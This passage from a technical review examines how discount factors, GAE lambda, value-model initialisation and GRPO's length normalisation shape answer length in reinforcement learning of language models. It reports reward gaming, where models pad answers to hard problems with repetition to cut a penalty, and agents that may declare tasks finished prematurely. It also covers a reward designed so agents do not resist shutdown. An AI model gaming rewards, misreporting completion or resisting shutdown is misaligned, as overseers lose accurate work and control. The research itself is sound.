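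### Discounting only the reasoning

The most direct test comes from Ayoub and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They wanted to know whether real training would follow their theorem, in which accuracy comes first and shortness second. Using GRPO, they trained four models with and without a discount. The prompt asked the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags, and an answer with $K$ tokens of reasoning earned

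$$R=\gamma^{K}\,r_{\text{correct}}+r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards correct use of the tags. The discount applies only to the first term, and only reasoning tokens count towards it.

The usual discount gives early tokens less credit than late ones. Here the program computes one number for the whole answer and GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so the discount changes how answers rank against each other but not how credit is divided within an answer.

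Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a mild discount pushes towards shortness about as hard as a strong one on questions that the model always gets right. For example, without a discount, four right answers with 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens of reasoning all earn 1, and the model learns nothing from them. At $\gamma=0.9999$ the rewards run from 0.985 down to 0.970, and the division turns these small differences into advantages of +1.34 for the shortest answer and −1.34 for the longest. At $\gamma=0.999$, a discount ten times as strong, the advantages are +1.36 and −1.32. The push weakens only when the differences become so small that the constant in the denominator outweighs the standard deviation.

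The value of $\gamma$ matters more when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose two of four answers are right, one after 200 tokens and the other after 1,000. At $\gamma=0.999$, the longer one receives a reward of 0.37, slightly above the group's mean of 0.30. At $\gamma=0.998$, it receives 0.14, below the mean of 0.20, so training makes this right answer less likely.

Ayoub and colleagues tuned the strength of their KL penalty, and how often to refresh its reference model, for the best accuracy in runs without a discount. They kept both settings for the discounted runs. Their experiments don't include a discounted run without the penalty, so they don't measure how often the model would otherwise collapse into stopping early.

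When researchers discounted the whole answer, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the verifier needed or shortened the answer itself, for instance by dropping zeros from a long integer. Neither behavior maximizes reward at any sensible discount. At $\gamma=0.999$, saving one token raises the reward for a right answer by about 0.1%, but dropping a zero makes the answer wrong, so it gets no reward. The errors probably arose because training pushed the model to use fewer tokens in general, including tokens that the answer needed.

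### Shorter answers at the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, with answers capped at 786 tokens, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a cap of 2,048. They averaged the results over three training runs, each with ten evaluations. They trained Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B on part of DeepScaleR, another collection of mathematics problems, with a cap of 4,096. For these two models, they averaged five evaluations on other tests, including the American competition AIME 2025 and a set of olympiad problems.

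| Model and test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
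| Phi-4, olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, olympiad problems | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter in every case, including on two tests not shown here. The largest loss of accuracy was 1.2 points, for Phi-4 on the olympiad problems. The gains on AIME amount to few extra correct answers because the competition has only 30 problems; Phi-4's gain of 5.3 points equals 1.6 problems. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, both larger models gained about ten points.

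In a separate experiment on GSM8K, Ayoub and colleagues varied the discount factor $\gamma$ for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. They raised the cap on answer length to 1,536 tokens because the earlier cap had cut off many answers. Lower values of $\gamma$ reliably shortened the answers, and the lowest also reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts.

The way the researchers chose $\gamma$ makes the main table less surprising. They tried several values, kept those whose training accuracy matched or beat the undiscounted run's, and reported the one with the shortest answers. They measured the reported accuracy separately, so this choice doesn't directly inflate it. But the results show only that a harmless discount exists for each of these tasks, not that a designer could pick one without first doing several training runs.

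Some comparisons also changed the number of answers sampled. Shorter answers give a model less text to learn from, so where the difference mattered, the researchers sampled more answers for the discounted runs or fewer for the undiscounted ones. With answers 22% shorter, it takes 28% more of them to reach the same number of tokens. This is a fair comparison for someone with a fixed computing budget, but a weaker test of discounting alone, since a larger group also gives GRPO a steadier baseline. In some settings, though, the discounted runs matched the undiscounted ones with fewer samples.

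Repeated evaluations of the same model add little evidence, because the models always chose their most likely token and the results should differ only through small numerical effects. The three training runs are a better guide to how repeatable the GSM8K and MATH results are.

A bigger limitation is that the answers are short. None of the averages exceeds 1,264 tokens, while reasoning models often write many thousands, and the effect of a discount grows with length. The effect also depends on how long a model's answers are to begin with. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several methods of length control and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate average length in both mathematics and programming. A discount that shortens answers can preserve or even improve accuracy if a model starts above that length, but it lowers accuracy if the model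 is already below it.

### A reward that lengthens wrong answers

Yeo, Tong and colleagues published early evidence on much longer answers in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (February 2025). They taught Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B to imitate long solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained them with PPO on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. The models could write up to 14,336 tokens. The researchers used no discount and set GAE's $\lambda$ to 1.

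With a plain reward of 1 for a right answer, both models wrote increasingly long answers until they reached the length limit. Accuracy then fell, at some points to near zero, because so many answers were incomplete. The share of answers over the limit levelled off before it reached 100%, which Yeo and colleagues take as a sign that the limit acts as a length penalty. An unfinished answer earns 0, which becomes a negative advantage when the algorithm compares it with higher-scoring answers.

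To control the growth they designed what they call the cosine reward. For an answer of $L$ tokens with a limit of $L_{\max}$, it pays

$$R(L)=r_{\text{end}}+\tfrac12\,(r_{\text{start}}-r_{\text{end}})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

so the reward moves smoothly from $r_{\text{start}}$ for the shortest answers to $r_{\text{end}}$ for the longest. In the main version, right answers go from 2 to 1 and wrong ones from −10 to 0. An answer that hits the limit gets −10.

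| Share of the limit used | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| All of it | −10.00 | −10.00 |

Right answers should therefore get shorter and wrong ones longer. Combining a discount with a penalty for wrong answers has the same effect by accident, but Yeo and colleagues intended it because they wanted the model to think longer about problems it was likely to get wrong. With their reward, Llama's answer lengths and training accuracy became much more stable than with the plain reward, and its test results improved.

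Yeo and colleagues then varied the reward values. When the reward for a right answer rose with length, from 0 to 10, answers rapidly became much longer and the model became worse at finishing within the limit. In two other versions, the reward for a wrong answer still rose with length from −10 to 0, while the reward for a right answer fell from 6 to 5 or from 10 to 9. The version with lower rewards for right answers produced longer text. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as "trained risk aversion", since the ratio of the rewards sets how likely an answer must be to be right before giving it has a positive expected reward. For a very short answer, that threshold is 62.5% with the lower rewards and 50% with the higher ones.

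That explanation leaves out what the model could earn by continuing. It could keep writing and give the same answer just before the limit, where a wrong answer earns about 0 and a right one still earns about 5, or 9 with the higher reward. Answering at once is better than this only if the answer is at least 91% likely to be right. This threshold is the same in both versions, because raising the reward for right answers by 4 at every length doesn't change which length is best for a given chance of being right. But the model does lose more by hitting the limit, because it misses a larger reward as well as losing the 10 points. This could also explain why the higher reward led to shorter answers, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

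### Padding hard problems

Under the cosine reward, a quick wrong answer loses almost 10 points and one just short of the length limit loses almost nothing, so a model can reduce its penalty on a problem it can't solve by writing more. With enough training, the model did this, lengthening its answers to hard questions through repetition instead of new work. The word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues counted as a rough measure of how often the model tried another approach, became rarer. The pressure to pad was strongest when training accuracy was low.

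To discourage padding, Yeo and colleagues subtracted 0.05 points for every token in any run of 40 tokens that had already appeared in the answer. Repeating 200 tokens therefore lost 10 points, as much as the padding could gain. With the penalty, answers were shorter and test results were better. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves rather than as a single deduction at the end.

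Yeo and colleagues also tested whether a larger context window, which holds both the prompt and the answer, helps. Windows of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens left room for answers of up to 2,048, 6,144 and 14,336 tokens. With the same number of training samples, the 8,000-token window gave better results than the other two. They conclude that a model may need more training to make use of a larger window. But the cosine reward's curve stretches to fit the length limit, so enlarging the window also changed how much each extra token affected the reward, which could account for some of the difference.

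### A separate discount for each reward

A penalty for repetition should fall on the repeated words, while the reward for a right answer should reach back to the steps that led to it. Yeo and colleagues therefore gave each its own discount factor. With $\lambda=1$, the advantage of token $t$ becomes

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\left(\gamma_c^{\,l}\,r^{c}_{t+l}+\gamma_p^{\,l}\,r^{p}_{t+l}\right)-V(s_t)$$

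where $c$ marks the correctness reward and $p$ the repetition penalty. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with six combinations. TheoremQA tests university-level science and mathematics, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Correctness discount | Repetition discount | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
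| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

Slightly discounting the repetition penalty improved results on three of the four tests. Discounting the correctness reward was far more harmful. With a discount factor of 0.999, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on three tests, and with 0.99 it did worse on all four.

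With a discount factor of 0.99, a token 460 places before the end gets only 1% of the final reward, so in a solution of several thousand tokens, nearly all the tokens get almost no credit. As Yeo and colleagues lowered the discount factor for correctness, the model wrote "alternatively" more often and dropped approaches that didn't lead quickly to an answer. In the example they print, the model works on the equation $p(p(x))=x$ and switches ideas every sentence or two without following any through. They suggest that it had learned to undervalue steps that help only later.

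The suggestion is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately. The same runs also penalised wrong answers, and a discount makes such a penalty smaller the later it comes, which gave the model a second incentive to delay answering. The count of "alternatively" is also hard to interpret by itself, since it fell with the padding and rose with these abandoned approaches. Either way, this failure differs from premature stopping because the model gives up on an idea too soon but keeps writing.

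Discounting ruined the runs of Yeo and colleagues but did little harm to those of Ayoub and colleagues, partly because the reward shrinks with length. At $\gamma=0.999$, a right answer keeps 82% of its reward after 200 tokens but less than 1% after 5,000. The two groups also applied the discount differently. Ayoub and colleagues used it to compare complete answers and gave every token in an answer the same credit, while Yeo and colleagues gave early tokens less credit. A designer who only wants shorter answers doesn't need to reduce the credit for early tokens.

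### Agents that act in turns

An agent is a model that works in turns. In each turn, it writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Researchers usually discount an agent's reward by the turn, so an extra turn lowers the value of success but extra words within a turn don't. For an agent, premature stopping means declaring a task finished when it isn't.

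Discounting works well when the agent can't earn a reward by giving up. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with a hint after each guess that the number was higher or lower. Lower discount factors led to fewer turns, close to the average of about 5.6 they calculate for binary search, where each guess halves the remaining range. Every turn in this game is a guess, so the agent can only finish sooner by guessing better.

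They also argue, too strongly, that the incentive for speed doesn't fit GRPO, which treats the whole interaction as a single action. A designer can multiply the final reward by $\gamma$ once per turn before comparing the group, as Ayoub and colleagues did per token. However, GRPO in its usual form can't give the turns of one attempt different amounts of credit.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on harder tasks. It used AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications in which an agent carries out requests such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. Automatic checks determine whether the agent succeeded. An attempt ends when the agent declares the task complete or has used 50 turns. The method gives a reward of 1 for success and a smaller reward whenever a turn makes more of the checks pass, and it credits each turn with the rewards that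 follow it.

They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, with three runs for each setting, and compared a discount of 0.95 per turn with none:

| Model | Success, $\gamma=0.95$ | Success, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9B | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35B | 65.1% | 78.7% |

At the two larger sizes, the discounted version did worse than plain GRPO, which reached 72.8% and 75.0% without any reward for progress. The size of that gap is uncertain because the discounted version's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the largest model. Removing the discount had a similar effect on GiGPO, a second method with the same progress rewards. Its success rate rose from 57.0% to 74.4% at 35B and barely changed at 4B.

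Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". Each extra turn, whether idle or a useful look at the data, delays every later reward by one turn, which multiplies the value of those rewards to the earlier turns by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, they lose 5% of their value per extra turn. In the training records, when every attempt in a group of attempts at the same task had succeeded, the shortest attempt got the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of groups. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts without a discount, that share fell to between 5% and 16%.

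The effect on the finished agents depended on how hard the tasks were:

| Model and tasks | Turns, $\gamma=1$ | Turns, $\gamma=0.95$ | Success, $\gamma=1$ | Success, $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
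| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

With the discount, the smaller model used three fewer turns on easy tasks and succeeded almost as often. On hard tasks, the 9B model used seven fewer turns and succeeded half as often. Ma and colleagues write that easy tasks were almost unaffected, but in their own results the 9B model's success rate on those tasks fell by 6.6 points.

Some of these agents probably quit early, since they took fewer turns and failed more often. But Ma and colleagues didn't count how many failures ended with a false claim of completion. An agent can also save turns by skipping a check or acting before it has read enough, then fail after what looks like a full attempt. Separating these cases would require sorting the failed attempts by how they ended.

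One of their variants applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded. Success still fell from 78.2% to 73.6% for the 9B model and from 78.7% to 74.3% for the 35B model, while the 4B model was unaffected. So for the larger models, learning to prefer the quickest of several successful attempts also made them worse at tasks that needed more turns.

Other work on agents offers less evidence. Ma and colleagues report that Wang and Ammanabrolu, in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agree with Liu and colleagues that a discount below 1 doesn't fit methods that compare groups of multi-turn attempts. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a per-turn discount for agents that use tools, on the grounds that credit should reflect the order of the turns.

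### A discount that favours no length

All these discounts favor some lengths over others. Cullen and colleagues instead use a discount to train agents to have no preference between episode lengths, with the aim that they won't resist being shut down. An agent that prefers long episodes has a reason to prevent a shutdown. Their reward, called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories", shrinks each time the agent chooses the same length again, so an agent that always picks one length earns less reward than one that varies it.

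*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that agents trained with DReST in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares, learned to choose the available episode lengths with nearly equal probability. They still pursued their goals almost as well as possible within each length. A language model that answers questions needs a different behaviour, because the right length depends on the question. But DReST shows that a discount need not favour short episodes if it depends on how often the agent has chosen a length before, rather than on the length itself.

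## Why does PPO collapse to short answers when the reward ignores length?

A designer can calculate in advance how a discount will favour short answers, but in March 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance reported that PPO collapsed to short answers without one. They also used no length penalty or KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 32B, mainly on problems from past AIME competitions, and a verifier checked only the final answer, giving 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. As soon as training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy on the test problems fell.

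They reasoned that a verifier of this kind is unlikely to prefer any length, so the cause had to be in the advantages. They overlooked the length limit, which also favours shorter answers. But the collapse disappeared once they corrected the value model, so the limit can't be the main cause.

### Starting the value model from a reward model

In PPO for language models, researchers commonly start the value model as a copy of a reward model, which scores complete answers. Both models read text and output a single number, but the reward model has learned to score text only at the end token. It tends to give unfinished answers low scores because they are incomplete.

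A value model should instead predict the final reward. If the policy solves a problem 60% of the time, the correct prediction before the first token is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Later predictions should rise in answers that are going well and fall in the others, with no upward trend on average. The copied model's predictions rise only because the text is nearer its end.

GAE treats each rise in the predicted value as a positive temporal-difference error, and a token's advantage is a weighted sum of the errors from that token onward. If the predictions rise by 0.001 per token and $\lambda=0.95$, a token far from the end gets an advantage of about +0.02, even if it made a right answer no more likely. Yuan and colleagues plotted advantage against token position and found this inflation, which was greatest for the earliest tokens.

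### From inflated advantages to shorter answers

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to favour early tokens and therefore writes shorter answers. They measured the inflated advantages but only argued for this conclusion, and the argument is incomplete. By itself, an inflated advantage in the middle of an answer makes the end token less likely there, which should encourage the model to keep writing.

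The GAE formula suggests a more direct explanation. Let $b_t$ be the amount by which the value model's prediction before token $t$ is too low. With no discount, this error raises the estimated advantage of the end token by $b_t$. It changes the estimated advantage of any other token by

$$b_t-(1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge1}\lambda^{l-1}\,b_{t+l}$$

where the sum covers the remaining positions in the answer. The first term, $b_t$, is the same for every token the model could have written at that position, so its effect on the update cancels out on average. The second term is a weighted average of the errors that follow, mostly those at the next few dozen positions when $\lambda=0.95$. It lowers the advantage of continuing but not of stopping. If the value model also gives the coming text too low a value, training therefore favours stopping.

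For example, suppose a model will be right 60% of the time if it continues, for an average reward of 0.2, and 50% of the time if it stops now and guesses, for an average reward of 0. Continuing is better, but suppose the value model predicts −0.3 here and for the next few hundred tokens. Stopping then has an average advantage of 0 − (−0.3) = +0.3. With $\lambda=0.95$, continuing has an advantage of about 0, because the later predictions are just as low. With $\lambda=1$, continuing would have an average advantage of 0.2 − (−0.3) = +0.5, and training would correctly favour it.

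This explanation fits how the collapsed models behaved. A follow-up paper, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), reports that a model trained with plain PPO ended up answering questions without reasoning. Measuring the end token's advantage at different positions would test the explanation, but neither group reports doing this.

### Lambda as a second discount

With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the temporal-difference error at the end of an answer contributes only about 0.6% of its size to the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. Even without a discount, almost none of the final reward directly reaches the early tokens of a long answer.

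However, lowering $\gamma$ changes the goal, because a late reward becomes worth less even when the value model is perfect, while lowering $\lambda$ changes only the estimate. In the earlier example, the mistake "340 − 68" lowered the chance of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.1. A perfect value model's estimate falls immediately, so the mistake gets an advantage of −0.8 on average at any $\lambda$, however far away the end is. With $\gamma=0.95$ and the end 100 tokens away, the same mistake would have an advantage of only about −0.005.

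A low $\lambda$ is therefore harmless when the value model is accurate, but it can slow the correction of the value model's errors. PPO usually trains the value model towards its old prediction plus the GAE advantage. With $\lambda=0.95$, the target for an early token depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions for the tokens soon after it, and those predictions may also be wrong. With $\lambda=1$, the predictions cancel out and the target is the final reward.

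### Value pretraining and separate lambdas

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO. The first is value pretraining, in which they sample answers from the frozen policy and train the value model on the actual final rewards before the policy's first update. The second is a separate $\lambda$ for each network, with $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages.

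With a context window of 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, PPO with value pretraining alone scored 29.4%, and PPO with both changes scored 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. With 16,000 tokens, PPO with both changes scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%. After 100 steps of policy training, models whose value networks were pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% respectively. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the longest pretraining may have caused overfitting.

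They also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the value model's at 1:

| Policy $\lambda$ | Weight of the final surprise 100 tokens earlier | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 41.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 29.4% |

The drop at $\lambda=1$ probably comes from noisier advantages. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a value model tolerates this noise better than a policy does.

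The score of 29.4% appears both in this table and in the test without separate lambdas, and two of the three other measures also match. If both rows describe the same run, "without separate lambdas" means $\lambda=1$ for both networks. The fall from 41.9% to 29.4% would then show how much noisy policy updates hurt the score, not the effect of the reward fading before it reaches the value model.

Yuan and colleagues also argue mathematically that the policy can use any value function without biasing its updates. This is true at $\lambda=1$, where the value prediction serves only as a baseline. At lower settings, the advantage estimate also includes predictions for later states, which depend on the token the model has just written. Errors in those predictions can bias the updates, which is why a badly initialised value model could do so at $\lambda=0.95$.

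*VAPO* provides a clearer test of each change. It adds five more modifications to the two above, then removes each in turn. The scores are for AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| All seven changes | 60% |
| Without the length-adaptive lambda | 45% |
| Without separate lambdas | 33% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Plain PPO | 5% |

Without value pretraining, the model collapsed just as it did with plain PPO, even though the other six changes were still in place. This result is the strongest evidence that the value model's starting point causes the collapse.

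The length-adaptive lambda addresses a problem with any fixed setting. At 0.95, the estimate depends mainly on the next 20 or so tokens, which may be a fifth of a short answer but only 0.2% of one with 10,000 tokens. For an answer of $l$ tokens, *VAPO* instead sets the policy's $\lambda$ to

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha\, l},\qquad \alpha=0.05$$

which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The main range of the estimate is then always about 5% of the answer. But even with this rule, the final surprise has a weight of only about two billionths at the first token, whatever the length. The early part of the answer still depends on the value model for nearly all its credit.

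### Could the starting policy be the cause?

Another ByteDance group saw a similar collapse and attributed it to the policy's starting point. In *Balanced Actor Initialization*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used PPO on a model that had been trained to imitate the long reasoning of stronger models. Its answers shortened within the first few steps and stayed short for the rest of the 3,000 training steps. The researchers argue that imitation had made the model too specialised, so it changed abruptly once training rewarded something else.

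As a remedy, they averaged the weights of this model with those of an instruction-following model and the original pretrained model. Every mixture they tried reduced or removed the collapse, and answers grew longer during training in the more balanced ones. The value model still started as a copy of the reward model and $\lambda$ was still 0.95, so these two choices don't always cause a collapse, and the policy's starting point also matters.

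However, Zheng and colleagues used a learned reward model, which may itself have preferred short answers. They describe the shortening as a way of getting higher scores without careful reasoning, which is a different failure from the one Yuan and colleagues saw with a verifier that checked only the result. Zheng and colleagues also didn't try value pretraining, which would have shown whether correcting the value model, without changing the policy, was enough to prevent the collapse.

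### How accurate are value models on long answers?

Value pretraining can prevent the collapse without making the value model good at judging individual steps. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested this by training value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the success of one fixed policy. The larger models were no more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between repeats.

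They then used Yuan and colleagues' method to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It averaged 50.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.2% for GRPO. This 0.2-point lead is much smaller than the ten-point lead that Yuan and colleagues had found on AIME in a different setting. Shan and colleagues did better, at 51.9%, with a value model that writes out its reasoning about a partial answer before scoring it. This took about 2.1 times as much computation per training step as standard PPO.

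In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a value model can tell good steps from bad ones. They stopped answers at nine points, had the policy finish from each point 128 times, and used the share of right answers to estimate the true value. In one answer, the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, and its estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, but the value model's prediction rose by 0.04. Overall, the value model was no better than chance at predicting the direction of change. It was correct 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end.

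Such errors matter most when $\lambda$ is low, because the advantage then depends on changes in the predictions over a short stretch of tokens. Wang and colleagues changed the value model so that it adds up a contribution from each token instead of predicting each value separately. This raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics tests from 37.5% with plain PPO to 45.9%. PPO with this change beat plain PPO at every policy $\lambda$ they tried.

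In the same comparison, *VAPO* scored 37.6%, about the same as plain PPO, which raised the model's score from 23.1% to 37.5%. One likely reason plain PPO didn't fail is that Wang and colleagues trained its value model on actual final rewards. "PPO" in a 2026 comparison may therefore already include part of the remedy from 2025.

Other recent projects use similar settings. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses $\lambda=1$ throughout and, for its main run, trains the value model before the policy's first update. *Limite 1B* (2026) starts the value model as a copy of the policy rather than of a reward model, and trains it for 501 updates while the policy stays frozen. For an answer of $L$ tokens, it sets the policy's $\lambda$ to $0.5^{1/L}$, so that about half of the final surprise reaches the first token at any length, far more than under the *VAPO* rule.

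In that run, the average answer on AIME 2025 grew from 23,474 to 31,968 tokens, while accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.2%. But *Limite 1B* also raised the length limit in training from 61,440 to 126,976 tokens, so the value model may not have caused the longer answers.

### Do negative rewards make answers longer?

Fatemi and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about PPO. Their theorem for $\lambda$ below 1 considers an answer of $T$ tokens with a surprise of $R'$ at the end. The main term of the average loss is $-R'/(T(1-\lambda))$, so negative rewards favour long answers and positive rewards favour short ones.

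The proof adds up each surprise's contribution to all the advantages in an answer. The last surprise has weight 1 in the last token's advantage, $\lambda$ in the previous token's, $\lambda^2$ in the one before that, and so on. In a long answer these weights add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, so the last surprise has a weight of about $1/((1-\lambda)T)$ in the average over all $T$ tokens. If the earlier surprises are each at most $\epsilon$ in size, together they change the average by at most about $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$.

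The main term shrinks as the answer gets longer, but this error bound doesn't. The theorem therefore guarantees the sign of the loss only if $T\epsilon$ is smaller than $|R'|$. For an answer of 10,000 tokens and a final surprise of −0.5, each prediction must be within 0.00005 of the previous one. The value models that Yuan and colleagues started from a reward model didn't meet this condition, because their predictions rose throughout the answer. Most of the early rewards in those runs were probably −1, since the model solved few AIME problems, yet its answers became shorter.

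A more basic problem is that the theorem compares the loss at different lengths, while training follows the gradient. An update can only change the probabilities of the tokens in an answer the model has already written, not lengthen the answer, so a lower loss for long answers doesn't by itself mean that training will produce them.

Suppose $\lambda=1$, every answer gets a reward of −0.5, and the value model always predicts 0. Every token then has an advantage of −0.5, and the average loss is 0.5 at any length. Training still pushes towards longer answers, because the version of PPO in the theorem divides each answer's update by its length in tokens, $T$. The gradient is the same as if there were no division and the reward were $-0.5/T$, which is −0.005 for 100 tokens and −0.0005 for 1,000. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch, as *VAPO* does, largely removes this effect.

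With $\lambda=0.95$, answers also grow for a second reason. The value model's prediction of 0 is now too high, because the true value is −0.5. Stopping gets an advantage of −0.5, while continuing gets almost 0 as long as the end is far away, so the language model learns not to stop. The same kind of error can shorten answers when the value predictions are too low.

These two effects could explain why answers grew longer in Fatemi and colleagues' run on four unsolved problems, which used $\lambda=0.95$ and allowed up to 20,000 tokens. The push toward longer answers should fade as the value model learns to predict −0.5. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the prediction never quite reaches −0.5 because a penalty keeps each new prediction close to the previous one. But the penalty should only slow the learning, since the previous prediction also moves closer to −0.5 with every round.

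They also warn against $\lambda=1$. When they trained on unsolvable problems with that setting, the value model's targets began to grow exponentially after about 100 steps, although the reward stayed at −0.5. They attribute the growth to differences between the value model's early and late predictions. But at $\lambda=1$ those differences cancel out, and the target should be exactly −0.5. The growth therefore probably came from another part of the program, such as a KL penalty in the rewards. It isn't good evidence against training value models with $\lambda=1$, which worked for Yuan and colleagues and in several later projects.

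To test the other half of the theorem, Fatemi and colleagues trained models on three sets of four AIME problems, which the original model solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. With both PPO and GRPO, answers became shorter on all three sets as accuracy improved. On the hardest set, wrong answers initially outnumbered right ones by about five to one, so most rewards were negative. A simpler explanation is that these models' right answers tend to be shorter than their wrong ones, so making right answers more likely also reduces the average length.

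## How does GRPO change length without being told to?

GRPO has no value model, so the faulty value predictions that made PPO's answers collapse can't occur. It can still favour some lengths over others, even when the verifier checks only the final answer, because it divides each answer's loss by the answer's length and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation within the group. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, these differences are zero and only the KL penalty changes the policy.

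### Dividing by the length of the answer

Suppose a group of eight contains four right answers of 100 tokens each and four wrong ones of 1,000 tokens each. Half the answers are right, so the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group, so if we ignore the common factor of 1/8, the end token gets a push of +1/100 in a right answer and −1/1,000 in a wrong one. Training therefore encourages stopping after the right answers ten times as strongly as it discourages stopping after the wrong ones. If the wrong answers were 2,000 tokens long, the push against stopping after them would be half as strong.

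In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones. They suggested that the formula could have caused some of the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during reinforcement learning, which many researchers took as a sign of deeper reasoning.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. In the code, a constant such as the maximum answer length replaces each answer's own length. They show that this restores the standard policy gradient, in which subtracting the group's mean reduces noise without changing the average update.

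One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on MATH problems with a reward of 1 or 0. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but only under GRPO did they keep growing after the reward began to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO and was about as accurate. The result was similar for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with extra mathematical pretraining.

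Long wrong answers are weak evidence on their own that GRPO lengthens them, because hard questions take longer and are more often answered wrong, whatever the training method. Fatemi and colleagues found that Phi-4's right answers on MATH-500 averaged 529 tokens and its wrong ones 1,107. Dr. GRPO's shorter wrong answers are better evidence, although the experiment removed both divisions together and so can't show how much each contributed.

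Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text fills a window of fixed length, so the divisor is constant.

### Does the longer sum cancel the division?

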